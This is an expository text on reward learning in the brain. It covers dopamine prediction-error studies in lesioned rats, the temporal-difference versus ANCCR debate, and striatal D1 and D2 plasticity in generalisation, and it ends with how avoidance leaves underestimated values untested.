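A partial loss of value does not explain the results either. If half of a value-learning system disappears, the remaining half keeps learning from its errors until its own estimates are twice as large, and the errors fade as usual. The results also don't fit a mix of rats that had lost all their value estimates and rats that had lost none, because some neurons in the lesioned group should then have looked normal, and none did.

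The best-fitting model kept value learning intact but removed information about the state. The two wells look and feel alike from inside, so a rat has trouble telling them apart unless it remembers which way it went. Suppose the left well gives a drop worth 1 half a second after the rat arrives, and the right well gives nothing. A rat that can tell the wells apart learns estimates of 1 and 0, and its errors disappear. If it instead treats them as a single state and visits both equally often, it learns an estimate of about 0.5. Every drop then produces an error of about 0.5 and every missing drop an error of about −0.5, however long the block lasts. Swapping which well gives the drop doesn't change these errors, because the average reward stays the same.

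This explains why the response to reward was weaker and why it did not fade. It also explains the free-choice trials, since a rat whose learning system cannot distinguish "about to go left" from "about to go right" cannot attach different values to them. It matches the data on missing rewards less well, because the example gives a small, constant negative error and the recordings showed no dip. However, dopamine neurons fire so slowly at rest that a small dip is hard to see. The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match the sham rats and left them unchanged for the lesioned rats. This is fairer than refitting them, but the comparison is still one of patterns, not exact numbers.

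Wilson, Takahashi and colleagues generalized this result into a theory in *Orbitofrontal Cortex as a Cognitive Map of Task Space* (2014). They propose that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the animal's current place in a map of the task, especially when the animal can't see where it is and has to use memory. In their theory, other parts of the brain then attach values to the places on the map.

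Wilson and colleagues tested the idea by dividing the 2011 data according to the kind of change. When the quick and slow wells swapped, the average reward across the two wells stayed the same, so a rat that merged the wells should have had no new error. In lesioned rats, firing did not differ between the start and end of that block. When the task changed from one drop to two, the average rose, and the errors appeared as predicted. Firing also changed at the final swap between big and small rewards, although the average should have stayed the same. Wilson and colleagues point out that the experimenters sometimes added a third drop in that block to keep a rat interested. Nobody recorded when, but 13 of the 14 example recordings they examined showed the extra drop. Adding it to the model removes the discrepancy, which makes the explanation plausible, but they made this change after seeing the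 data.

Older experiments with monkeys give the theory independent support. In one, reward was always at the location that the monkey had not chosen last time. With a five-second delay between trials, healthy monkeys got about 90 per cent right, while monkeys with orbitofrontal damage did no better than chance after 2,000 trials. Without the delay, damaged monkeys could learn to alternate, so they could evidently still learn from reward as long as they did not need to remember their last choice to know which state they were in.

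Recordings also suggest that the region represents whatever distinguishes the states of the current task. In one task with eight odours, the identity of an odour predicted reward, and about 77 per cent of orbitofrontal neurons distinguished between odours. In another, reward depended on whether an odour matched the previous one. Only 15 per cent of neurons distinguished between odours in that task, while 63 per cent distinguished a match from a mismatch.

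State and value can be hard to tell apart. Miller and colleagues found that silencing the region weakened the influence of older outcomes, and concluded that it supplies an existing value estimate for learning. But their result also fits a state description, because "the left port is the good one at the moment" is a hidden state that the rat can know only from older outcomes. The dopamine recordings favour the state description more clearly, because a simple loss of value does not reproduce them.

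### Timing, blocks and flavours

The theory leaves open where the values come from. In many models, they come from the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum. Takahashi, Langdon and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Specificity of Reward Prediction Errors Signaled by Putative Dopamine Neurons*, used the same task in seven rats with damage to the ventral striatum and nine with sham operations. In the rats with damage, dopamine neurons still responded to an extra drop, and the response still faded with learning. But when the same drop came sooner or later than before, the neurons signaled no error.

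The neurons responded as though each drop had come at the expected moment. If the rats had simply lost the ability to predict when a drop would arrive, every drop should have surprised them. The team explains this with a model that learns separately how much reward a state brings and how long the state lasts. The model calculates an error only when one state gives way to another. The arrival of a drop of sugar solution ends a state, but a missing drop can end one only if the model has learned when the drop was due. Without learned durations, the model stays in the same state and produces no error.

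The model also predicts no dip in firing when an extra drop stops coming. The data are inconclusive, because firing in the lesioned rats was neither significantly different from firing in the sham rats nor significantly below its resting level. The rats had practised for a long time and had damage on only one side, so the ventral striatum may matter more for predicting amounts early in learning.

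The hippocampus seems to contribute information on a longer timescale. Zhang, Takahashi and colleagues (2024), in *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, repeated the task with nine rats that had hippocampal damage and five controls. Dopamine neurons in the damaged hemisphere barely reacted to changes in reward. Only 5 of 66 significantly changed their response to unexpected drops of reward during a block, and 2 of 66 to missing drops, compared with 13 and 7 of 44 in the controls. But their responses to the odours changed almost normally as the better well switched sides.

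If the rats had lost all their errors, the odours should have kept their old values. Zhang and colleagues first tried a model like the one for orbitofrontal damage, in which the learner confuses the two wells. It did not reproduce the odour results, and it predicted a strong response the first time a second drop arrived in a session, which the lesioned rats did not show. A better model had a separate set of states for each block, with hippocampal damage making the learner unsure which block it is in. When an unexpected drop arrives, this learner infers that the block has changed and switches to the values it already holds for the new block, so little error remains to update the values.

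Zhang and colleagues then applied their model to all three kinds of damage.

| Damaged region | Dopamine errors at the time of reward | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Weaker and persistent for reward, absent for missing reward | Which well the rat has gone to |
| Ventral striatum | Present for extra drops, absent for changes in timing | How long each state lasts |
| Hippocampus | Almost absent | Which block the rat is in |

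The sugar solution was the same in all three cases, and the innate response to it was presumably intact, but what the animals could learn from it depended on how the rest of the brain had divided up the task.

Another experiment suggests that the error doesn't concern only the amount of reward. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex* (2024), Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues gave rats chocolate or vanilla milk, which the rats liked equally. In five control rats, dopamine neurons fired more when the flavour changed, and the response faded as the rats got used to the change. In nine rats with hippocampal damage, firing was low before and after the change. In nine with orbitofrontal damage, it stayed high, as if the flavour remained a surprise on every trial.

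The persistent response suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex helps predict which reward is coming, and that without it those predictions do not update when the reward changes. Disrupting the region's activity in people with magnetic stimulation similarly prolonged the response to a changed reward. This fits Stalnaker and colleagues' finding that some orbitofrontal neurons distinguish chocolate from vanilla. It also partly answers Schultz's worry that a single error number cannot specify the kind of reward, but it means that the temporal-difference formula is at best an incomplete description of what dopamine neurons compute.

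### When experience corrects the mistakes

In the tone-and-light example, four trials removed most of the mistake because the rat could tell the two cues apart and encountered both on every trial. The rat updates its last estimate before the juice from the juice alone, so accuracy spreads backwards from the reward, as the mistake did.

More experience does not help a learner that merges two states. Its estimate of 0.5 for both wells is the best single number available, and it stays there because the errors of 0.5 and −0.5 cancel out. To correct the estimate, the learner has to change how it divides the task into states, and a reward signal alone does not specify how.

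A worse problem can arise when estimates share some of their stored information, as they must in any brain or program that cannot keep a separate number for every situation. Learning one estimate from another, which computer scientists call bootstrapping, can then make errors grow. In a simple example, state A leads to state B and neither brings any reward. The learner stores a single number, w, and values A at w and B at 2w. The correct value of w is 0, but it starts at 1, with γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. At A, the error is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, so w rises to 1.08. That also raises the estimate for B from 2 to 2.16, which makes the next error at A larger. If the learner updates only at A, w grows by 8 per cent each time and reaches about 47 after 50 updates. Updating at B as well would stop this, because nothing follows B and its negative error would lower w by 40 per cent each time.

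The same result can occur even when the learner neglects no state. In 1995 the computer scientist Leemon Baird published a counterexample with seven states and no reward in any of them. Six of the states lead to the seventh, which leads back to itself. Eight stored numbers, called weights, determine the seven estimates, and setting every weight to 0 would make all the estimates correct. The learner updates all seven states equally often, yet the weights can grow without limit. This can happen because the learner doesn't update states in proportion to how often it would visit them. If it actually moved through these states, it would spend nearly all its time in the seventh, but that state gets only one update in seven.

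If a learner of this kind updates each state's value as often as its own behaviour takes it there, and gradually lowers its learning rate, its weights settle. Sutton and Barto use the name "deadly triad" for the dangerous combination of bootstrapping, shared estimates and learning about behaviour other than one's own. Values in a brain cannot grow without limit, because neurons can fire only so fast. But an animal that mentally replays some events much more often than it experiences them could have a milder version of the same mismatch. Even when the weights settle, they may settle on a compromise that is wrong for individual states, as they do for the rat that merges the wells.

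### The dispute over what dopamine signals

All this assumes that dopamine carries something like the temporal-difference error, which Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) dispute in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They propose that when something important happens, an animal looks back to find what came before it. The animal learns what fraction of rewards followed a cue, rather than what fraction of cues were followed by reward. If a bell rings 100 times and food follows only 10 times, but food never comes without the bell, then the bell predicts food 10 per cent of the time but has preceded food 100 per cent of the time. Their model, ANCCR, learns the backward association and combines it with the overall rates of cues and rewards to calculate the forward prediction. On this account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its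 cause.

Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests for which the two accounts predict different results, and measured dopamine release in the mouse nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. In the simplest test, untrained mice received drops of sugar solution at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. Under the temporal-difference account, the first drops should produce the largest dopamine response, because the mice later learn to expect sugar in the box. Instead, the response grew with experience in every mouse, even though the mice licked eagerly from the first drop.

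Another test examined whether value spreads backward from a reward to earlier cues. Mice received one cue, then a second, then sugar, and the experimenters suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. With that much suppression, their temporal-difference model predicted that the mice would not learn to lick and that dopamine would fall at the first cue. Instead, all the mice learned, and dopamine rose at the first cue. In a further test, cues no longer led to sugar, and the dopamine response to the cues lasted long after the mice had stopped licking.

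These are serious problems for the standard model, but they depend on what the model treats as a state. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every possible set of states, and complain that the freedom to choose the states currently makes the temporal-difference account impossible to refute.

In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) replied with a version of the temporal-difference account that has states for the time between trials. Their mice learned that an odour led to water 75 per cent of the time. One group then began to receive extra water without warning, while another received the same amount of extra water, but always after a different odour. In both groups, the original odour now preceded half of all the rewards, so a simple backward count would predict the same response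 in both. But licking to the original odour fell only in the group that received extra water without warning. The dopamine response to that odour fell in both groups, but by less in the group whose extra water followed a different odour.

The explanation depends on the second value term in the error, which is subtracted. Suppose the odour raises the mouse's estimate to 0.7. If the estimate while waiting between trials is 0, the odour produces an error of 0.7. If free water has raised the waiting estimate to 0.3, the error is only 0.4, although the odour predicts reward as well as before. Announced water raises the waiting estimate less, because it comes only after an odour and a delay. A temporal-difference model without any states between trials does not produce the effect at all. To show that they had not just chosen convenient states, Qian and colleagues trained an artificial neural network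 to predict reward from the odours and water alone, using only temporal-difference errors. The network developed similar states and reproduced the main results.

Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, suggest that mice may come to treat two odours that lead to the same water as partly equivalent, which would protect the original odour when another one signals the extra water. This reconciles ANCCR with the result, but the original model did not include it, so both sides now rely on an added assumption.

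Their own experiment is harder to explain in other ways. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar half the time. Tone A then stopped leading to sugar. Some mice heard only tone A in this phase, while others also continued to receive sugar after tone B. Once all the mice had stopped responding to both tones, each tone again led to sugar half the time. Mice that had heard only tone A relearned it within a few trials, so they had kept some memory of it. Mice that had received sugar after tone B relearned tone A as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40 per cent never did. Suppressing dopamine neurons when the sugar arrived after tone B prevented this loss.

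Another group of mice had five days of tone A without sugar before they received sugar after tone B, and they still relearned A slowly. This counts against the explanation that defenders of prediction errors usually give for fast relearning, which is that the animal infers a new situation in which the tone is worthless and keeps its old values for the old situation. If so, five days should have been enough to store the old value safely. ANCCR predicts the slow relearning, because the backward association changes when a reward arrives without the cue. The kind of neural network that Qian and colleagues used did not reproduce even the difference between the first two groups.

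Other findings count against the simplest temporal-difference model. According to *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, dopamine began to respond to a cue after about 25 trials without reward, but dipped for a missing reward only after about 107. In a standard model the two responses should develop together. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* reports three experiments that artificially activated dopamine neurons while rats learned. The cues became associated with the events that followed but, unlike the tone in the equations, did not acquire value of their own. In support of the model, *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* cites recordings in monkeys that match the temporal-difference error in size as well as direction. It also argues that the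 neurons' errors reflect both values that an animal works out on the spot and cached values, which are stored estimates the animal uses without working out the outcome again.

The simple model in which dopamine adds value to a fixed list of cues is probably wrong. It is less clear whether a temporal-difference model with richer states can explain the newer results or whether something like ANCCR will replace it. Either way, the lesion studies show directly that the same drop of sugar solution produces different dopamine responses when learned information is missing. Dopamine also depends on learning in ANCCR, because a cue's importance comes from its history with reward. A mistaken dopamine signal may also affect behaviour more directly. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* reports that animals' responses to a cue followed the dopamine released by the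 cue more closely than the cue's estimated value, so a wrong error signal could affect what an animal does before the animal learns anything from it.

The two accounts differ on how a learned association is corrected. In the temporal-difference equations, a cue loses value each time it appears without a reward. In ANCCR, presenting the cue a hundred times without a reward can stop the animal from responding but leave the cue's association with reward intact. Removing the association requires delivering the reward without the cue.

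## How brains value sounds, pictures and foods that were never rewarded

The tones, lights and odours in the dopamine experiments gained their value by coming before a reward. Animals and people also value things that have never been followed by a reward. A mouse that licks when it hears one tone will often lick when it hears a new one, and a diner can decide against an unfamiliar dish after reading the ingredients. The reward signal has had no chance to correct these values, so their accuracy depends on how the brain generalizes from what it already knows.

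### How dopamine strengthens a connection

The main neurons of the striatum receive many of their signals at dendritic spines, tiny bumps on the neuron's branches. Larger spines tend to make stronger connections. When a tone comes before a drink, signals about the tone reach the spines first and dopamine follows. In *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014), Sho Yagishita measured how soon the dopamine has to follow.

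The experiment used thin slices of mouse nucleus accumbens and studied neurons that carry D1, one of the two main kinds of dopamine receptor. A laser released glutamate, a chemical that excites neurons, at a single spine, and immediately afterwards an electrode made the neuron fire three times. This pairing happened ten times within a second. Flashes of blue light made nearby fibres release dopamine for about a third of a second. Yagishita repeated the whole sequence 15 times, once every ten seconds, and varied when the dopamine release began.

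The spine grew most when the dopamine began 0.6 seconds after the start of the glutamate pulses. It also grew clearly more with dopamine at 1 second than without dopamine. Dopamine that came 1 second before the pulses started, at the same moment or 5 seconds after did not clearly increase growth. Yagishita puts the effective delay at 0.3 to 2 seconds. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, a review, points out that these delays are measured from the start of a one-second burst of input. Dopamine with a delay of 1 second therefore arrived just as the input ended.

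The order matters because input and firing together let calcium into the neuron, and the calcium primes an enzyme. If dopamine then reaches the D1 receptors, the enzyme makes a messenger molecule called cyclic AMP, which starts a chain of reactions that enlarges the spine. Without the priming, a second enzyme clears the cyclic AMP from the neuron's thin outer branches before it can build up. When Yagishita blocked this second enzyme with a drug, dopamine enlarged the spines at delays of 0 and 2 seconds too. Blocking D1 receptors prevented the growth, but blocking D2 receptors, the other main kind, did not.

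Only the spine that had received glutamate grew, even though the early reactions spread to its neighbours. Dopamine can therefore reach a large part of the striatum and still strengthen only the connections that have just been active. But some connections respond only to the rewarded tone, while others respond to many tones. If both kinds were active just before the drink, both get stronger, and those that respond to many tones will give some of the new value to tones the mouse has never heard.

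Experiments on brain slices can't show that the same time window applies to learning in a living animal, but the behavioural evidence Yagishita cites is consistent with that. Animals were much worse at learning to stimulate their own reward circuits when the stimulation came a second late. They can learn about rewards that come 20 seconds late, but that usually takes days of training and may depend on other brain regions.

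### From one tone to its neighbours

Yagishita, Haruo Kasai and colleagues then studied what happens when no reward follows a similar tone. They were looking for a dopamine signal that occurs only when an expected reward fails to arrive, according to the University of Tokyo's *A new window into psychosis* (2020). They trained mice to expect a reward after a tone and counted how often the mice licked a tube. Afterwards, the mice also licked at tones of other pitches.

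The researchers then mixed rewarded trials of the original tone with unrewarded trials of the others. In one version, nine mice heard a 10 kHz tone on 40 unrewarded trials and a 16 kHz tone on another 40. The mice learned to lick mainly when they heard the rewarded tone. In two other groups of six, the researchers changed which pitches brought a reward, and every mouse again became more selective, so the result did not depend on a particular pitch.

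The proposed mechanism involves both types of striatal output neuron. Those that promote movement mostly carry D1 receptors, and those that suppress it mostly carry D2 receptors.

1. The reward triggers a burst of dopamine. D1 receptors detect it, and the connections that the tone has just activated get stronger.
2. A similar tone activates some of the same connections, so the mouse expects a reward and licks. This spread of responding depended on D1 receptors in the nucleus accumbens.
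3. No reward arrives, and dopamine dips below its resting level for less than a second.
4. D2 receptors detect the dip. They bind dopamine about a hundred times more tightly than D1 receptors do, according to *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning*, so they are probably well occupied even at rest. While occupied, they hold back the production of cyclic AMP. The dip releases this brake, and recently active spines on the D2 neurons grow. In slices, a dip of 0.4 seconds was enough.
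5. The next time the similar tone plays, it activates the D2 neurons more strongly, and they oppose the response that the D1 neurons promote.

A small calculation shows why the mouse needs to hear both tones. Suppose a tone's value is the total strength of the D1 connections it activates minus that of the D2 connections it activates. The rewarded tone activates inputs X and Y, and the similar tone activates Y and Z. Training with a reward of 1 has raised the D1 connections from X and Y to 0.5 each, and all other connections are at 0. The rewarded tone is worth 1, which is correct, but the similar tone is worth 0.5, which is too high.

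The similar tone now plays and no reward follows, so the error is −0.5. If each active D2 connection grows by a quarter of the size of the error, those from Y and Z rise to 0.125, and the value of the similar tone falls to 0.25. Because the rewarded tone also uses Y, its value falls from 1 to 0.875. The next reward is therefore better than expected by 0.125, and the D1 connections from X and Y grow by about 0.03 each, which raises the value of the rewarded tone to about 0.94. If the two tones keep alternating, their values approach 1 and 0. If the mouse hears only the similar tone, the value of that tone also approaches 0, but the value of the rewarded tone ends up too low.

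Further tests support the role of D2 neurons in this account. Blocking the chemical reactions that enlarge spines in the nucleus accumbens made it harder for mice to learn the difference between the tones. Methamphetamine had a similar effect. Treated mice had smaller dopamine dips after unrewarded tones and kept responding to those tones. Their dopamine response to the reward itself did not differ significantly from that of untreated mice, but each group had only six or seven mice.

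Sulpiride, an antipsychotic drug that blocks D2 receptors, reversed the problem if the mice received it while they were learning to tell the tones apart, but not if they received it only at the final test. This suggests that methamphetamine had impaired the learning and not just the mice's ability to hold back from licking. It also means that hearing a tone without getting a reward is not always enough to correct the tone's learned value. The mice given methamphetamine heard the unrewarded tone, expected a reward and got nothing, but their estimates stayed too high because the dopamine dip was weaker.

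*The critical balance between dopamine D2 receptor and RGS*, a 2021 modelling study, concludes that a D2 neuron can detect a short dip in dopamine only if it has the right balance of D2 receptors and RGS, the proteins that regulate their signalling. The simulations suggest that this balance is disrupted in schizophrenia. Yagishita and Kasai likewise propose that people with psychosis may be unable to correct exaggerated predictions, and may therefore see malice in harmless strangers. This idea is plausible, but experiments in which mice lick at the wrong tone are weak evidence about human delusions.

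Work in marmosets supports a different role for D2 receptors. *Distinct roles for primate caudate dopamine D1 and D2 receptors* describes an experiment in which monkeys with fewer D1 receptors or fewer D2 receptors in the caudate, an upper part of the striatum, had to learn which pictures to choose. Monkeys with fewer D1 receptors performed like normal ones, while those with fewer D2 receptors performed erratically. The researchers think that losing D2 receptors disrupted how the monkeys used what they had learned, rather than the learning itself. The sulpiride result is hard to reconcile with this view as a general rule, but the two experiments differ in species, brain region and task, so both conclusions could hold for the cases tested.

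When the original tone stopped bringing a reward, the mice stopped licking at it, but surprisingly, this change did not involve dopamine dips or D2 neurons. A Japanese-language release from the University of Tokyo (2020) attributes the change to a switch of situation, the kind of explanation that Jeong's relearning experiment called into question. The release also suggests that D1 and D2 neurons generalise and discriminate separately within each situation.

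### Pictures linked by memory

Overlapping connections can explain why value spreads between similar tones, but people also transfer value between things that look nothing alike. *Preference by Association* (Wimmer and Shohamy, 2012) showed this with pictures and small amounts of money. Edwards (2012) describes the procedure in *Study links hippocampus with unconscious bias*. In the first phase, 31 volunteers in a brain scanner saw pictures of faces, body parts and landscapes, each paired with a circle that had a coloured pattern. In the second phase they saw only the circles, half of which earned them a dollar. In the third phase they chose between two circles or between two of the other pictures.

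Wimmer and Shohamy excluded three people who showed no sign of learning which circles earned money. Most of the others preferred a face or landscape that had been paired with a money-earning circle, although the picture itself had never earned any.

The simplest temporal-difference learner would not have this preference. Nothing in the first phase had value, so there was no prediction error to learn from. In the second phase, the dollar raised the value of the circle on the screen, but the face was absent, so its estimated value stayed at 0. The face gains value only if the person remembers its link to the circle, either when the dollar arrives or when making the choice.

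The brain scans suggested that this happened when people received the dollar. Different kinds of picture produce different patterns of activity in the brain's visual areas, so researchers can detect when someone looking at a circle is also recalling a face. Such reactivation during the second phase predicted a stronger preference later, as did activity in the hippocampus and the strength of its connection with reward regions. The people with the most active hippocampus also reported being unaware of the associations, so they probably weren't working out the answer deliberately.

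Brain scans can't establish that the hippocampus caused the preference, but animal experiments help. When researchers prevented connections in the rodent hippocampus from changing during an event that overlapped with an earlier one, the animals did not transfer what they learned back to the earlier setting. Rats also need a working orbitofrontal cortex to respond to a cue that has never come before food itself, only before another cue that has. This fits the theory that the region holds a map of the task, because the rat has to know which cue leads to which. Dopamine also matters before any reward appears. *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships* reports that activity at both receptors helps animals learn that one neutral cue goes with another.

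Later studies disagreed about when people connect the memories. Some found signs of recall when the reward arrived, as Wimmer and Shohamy had, while others found them only when people faced a choice. *Proactive and reactive construction of memory-based preferences* (Nicholas, Daw and Shohamy, 2025) tested both possibilities in one experiment with 39 people. The participants first learned that certain pictures came before others, then that some of the second pictures brought a reward. When they then chose between the first pictures, they again tended to prefer those linked to a reward.

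In one condition, either of two pictures could come before the same second picture. When that second picture later brought a reward, participants had two earlier pictures to recall, and the memories competed. In the other condition, a single first picture could lead to either of two second pictures, so participants had only one earlier picture to recall at the time of reward.

Nicholas and colleagues trained a computer program to recognise from brain activity whether someone was seeing a face, a scene or an object, then used it to look for signs that people were recalling pictures not on the screen. When there was only one earlier picture to recall, people who recalled it more during reward learning than during the later choice chose more accurately. They also seemed to choose slightly faster, though the evidence for this was weaker. When memories competed, people relied more on recall while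 choosing. So both kinds of study were probably right, and the timing of recall depends on how many memories a person has to search.

The timing could affect how easily the value can be corrected. Suppose a circle stops paying. Someone who works out the face's value when choosing will think of the circle, remember that it no longer pays, and lose interest in the face. But if the face gained a value of its own when the dollar first arrived, learning that the circle is now worthless may not change that value. To correct it, the person would have to recall the face again, or choose it and be disappointed. Nicholas and colleagues did not lower the value of the second pictures afterwards, so they did not test this prediction.

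### Foods nobody had tasted

People can also value something by combining what they know about its parts. In 2013, researchers at University College London and the University of Oxford studied this with 13 unusual foods, each made from two familiar ingredients. The foods included tea jelly, pea mousse, onion mints and a smoothie of avocado and raspberry. In a brain scanner, 19 people chose between pairs of these foods without having tasted or smelled any of them. Afterwards they bid for the foods in an auction designed to reveal what each food was worth to them.

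During the choices, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the part nearest the brain's midline, rose with the value of the chosen food. This shows that the region was involved in valuing the food, but not how people arrived at the value. They could have imagined the tastes of tea and jelly together, or reasoned that most desserts are pleasant.

To find out, the researchers used repetition suppression. When the same group of neurons responds twice in quick succession, the second response is usually smaller. If a person imagines avocado and then tea jelly, the neurons for tea and for jelly have been resting and should respond fully. If the person imagines tea first, the neurons for tea have just been active, so the response to tea jelly should be smaller. We would not expect this difference if people valued tea jelly without thinking of tea.

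The response could also fall simply because two foods look alike. To avoid this, the researchers taught each participant to associate every food and ingredient with two abstract shapes. In the scanner, participants saw only a shape and imagined the food that went with it. By the end of training, they matched shapes to foods correctly about 98 per cent of the time.

In the first of three blocks of trials, the medial prefrontal cortex and hippocampus responded less to a new food after one of its own ingredients than after an ingredient of a different food. Imagining the new food therefore seems to have reactivated separate memories of its ingredients. Scientists still disagree about why repetition reduces the response, but the main explanations all predict this pattern if the new food and its ingredients activate the same neurons.

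The ingredients also became linked to each other. In the medial prefrontal cortex, the response to jelly was smaller after tea than after avocado, although the participants had never tasted tea and jelly together. The link was stronger in people who valued the new foods more (a correlation of 0.51, after allowing for how much they valued the ingredients). The size of that correlation is uncertain because there were only 19 participants, but the result suggests that imagining an appealing combination can change how the brain represents the foods in it.

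A second group of 19 people tasted each new food once before the experiment. They showed fewer signs of combining separate memories, most clearly in the hippocampus, so a single taste seems to have given them a more direct way to value the food. In the group that had not tasted the foods, these signs also faded after the first block. The researchers suggest that repeatedly imagining a food can build up a separate memory of it, much as eating it does. If they are right, a person can form a lasting value for a food through imagination alone, before ever tasting it.

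The guesses may still have been fairly good. The two groups' average values for the foods used in the imagination task did not differ significantly. However, large mistakes in opposite directions could cancel out in an average, with some people expecting to hate a food they would have loved and others the reverse.

Monkeys can also value new combinations. In a 2021 study by Alessandro Bongioanni and colleagues, monkeys chose between groups of coloured dots. The colour showed how much juice was on offer, and the number of dots showed the chance of getting it. If red means 0.4 ml and five dots mean a 50 per cent chance, choosing five red dots would earn the monkey 0.2 ml on average. The monkey can estimate this even if it has never seen five red dots.

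The scans identified a region of the medial frontal cortex similar in location to the one found in people. When the researchers then disrupted activity there with ultrasound, the monkeys valued new combinations differently. Disrupting nearby tissue did not have this effect. This is stronger evidence than the human scans, because the researchers changed the activity instead of only measuring it.

### When extending a value is a mistake

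An animal that valued only what it had already tried would have to learn about every berry separately. Extending a value to similar or associated things is useful when they tend to bring similar rewards, but it is misgeneralisation when the similarity or association no longer predicts the reward.

A preference for a picture linked to a reward can count as a correct inference or as a bias. Nicholas and colleagues treated it as a correct inference and scored people as more accurate when they showed it. Edwards calls the same kind of preference a bias and suggests that racism could come partly from such unconscious associations, through a form of guilt by association. Choosing the face is sensible if it really does lead to the rewarded circle, but the preference has no basis if the face only happened to appear next to the circle once. The brain activity that Wimmer and Shohamy measured doesn't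 show which is true, because the recall and the spread of value would be the same in both cases.

The innate reward circuits can't make this distinction in advance either. Before the unrewarded trials began, the mouse that licked at a new tone had no evidence that the tone was different, and its reward circuits had nothing to respond to.

Hearing the unrewarded tone while expecting a reward corrected the mouse's mistake. The mouse's head was held still, and it could not avoid the tone because the experimenters chose which tones it heard. Someone who expects to dislike tea jelly, however, can leave it on the plate, and then the low estimate goes untested.

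## Avoided outcomes and value estimates that are never tested

The diner's taste circuits would have responded accurately to a spoonful of tea jelly, but none reached the tongue.

The reward signal responds to what happens, and the learner needs that response to update a value estimate from experience. But the learner's existing estimates guide its choices, which influence what happens next. If an estimate is low enough to rule out an option, the learner won't have the experience that would correct the estimate, however reliable the reward signal is.

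### One bad visit

Suppose an animal can feed in two places. The safe place always yields food worth 1. The risky place yields 7 on half of all visits and −3 on the other half, when wasps sting the animal, so it is worth 2 on average. The animal values the safe place correctly at 1 and the risky place at 1.5, and it always goes wherever its estimate is higher. It therefore tries the risky place, and the wasps sting it. With a learning rate of 0.5 and nothing following the reward, the new estimate is:

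1.5 + 0.5 × (−3 − 1.5) = −0.75

From then on the animal goes to the safe place. Each visit yields the 1 unit of food the animal predicted, so the prediction error is zero and learning stops. The estimate for the risky place stays at −0.75, although the true value is 2. Over the next hundred visits the animal misses about 100 units of food. This loss produces no prediction error, because a prediction error does not compare what happened with what would have happened elsewhere.

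Good luck at the start only delays this. If the first visit yields 7, the estimate rises to 4.25, but a sting on the second visit lowers it to 0.625, which is again below 1. Three-quarters of such animals would abandon the better place within two visits, and all of them would eventually, because two stings in a row always bring the estimate below 1. The proofs that temporal-difference learning reaches the true values don't apply to an animal that has stopped visiting that place.

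### Why underestimates last longer

An animal usually corrects an overestimate by acting on it. Suppose the animal values a third place at 3, but there is never any food there. It goes, finds nothing, and lowers the estimate to 1.5. A second visit lowers it to 0.75, and the animal goes back to the safe place having lost very little.

In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will not sit on a cold one either. They argue that people and organisations may seem to dislike risk and novelty simply because they repeat whatever has worked. A risky option is more likely than a steady one to give a bad result at first, which leads the learner to drop it.

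Denrell and March found that slower learning reduces the bias, but the learner takes longer to abandon poor options. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first sting would have lowered the estimate only from 1.5 to 1.05, and the animal would have gone back. But it would also have needed 11 visits, instead of two, to give up on the empty place.

The bias can arise even when a learner doesn't avoid an option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner that takes fewer samples of an option after disappointing payoffs. The payoffs vary around a true average of 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average 1, the ten new samples bring the expected final average down to 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, the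 single new sample brings it up only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the mean final average across all learners is −0.141, below the true average, and about 59 per cent of learners end up below zero.

This learner weighs every payoff equally and still ends up with a biased belief. A learner that uses Bayes' rule to allow for how little it has seen does only somewhat better. Denrell proves that the beliefs of such Bayesian learners are right on average, but that under standard assumptions most of them still end up too pessimistic, balanced by a smaller number whose beliefs are well above the average. The bias shrinks as samples accumulate, so a learner that samples the option less often will eventually get close to the truth, but one that stops sampling it will not.

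A learner can correct an overestimate only if it survives the test. Survivors say the death cap mushroom tastes good, and it usually causes no symptoms for at least six hours, by which time the poison may have done fatal damage. The immediate reward signal is positive, and the pain may come too late for the eater to learn from it. When an outcome is irreversible, an underestimate is the safer mistake, which may be why mice flee from an expanding dark shape without first learning that birds are dangerous. But natural selection can only prepare animals for dangers their ancestors met. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* describes how some animals approach toxic things and others avoid beneficial ones in environments that people have changed quickly. It argues that learning often can't be relied on to fix either mistake.

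### Dogs that kept jumping

In the best-known experiment on avoidance, from 1953, the psychologists Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne put dogs in a box with two compartments separated by a barrier. The light above the dog went out, and ten seconds later the floor delivered a severe shock, which the dog could escape by jumping the barrier. The dogs soon learned to jump before the shock came. The experimenters then switched off the shock permanently, but the dogs kept jumping for 200 trials with no sign of stopping, and if anything they jumped sooner.

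The dogs had learned a very low value for staying and an acceptable one for jumping. Jumping still turned out as expected, so there was no error to learn from. The estimate for staying was now badly wrong, but no dog stayed long enough to discover this. Solomon (1964) pointed out that the same is true of a rat that learns to keep out of an alley where it has had shocks. Whether an animal learns to do something or not to do it, it stops getting shocks once it succeeds.

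Solomon, Kamin and Wynne also blocked the jump with a sheet of glass, so that the dogs had to stay and experience the absence of shock. This alone stopped only a minority of them from jumping once the glass was removed, so lack of experience was probably not the only reason they kept jumping. The dogs may have treated the trials with the glass as a different situation, or jumping may have become partly a habit. Animals trained with milder shocks often stop avoiding sooner.

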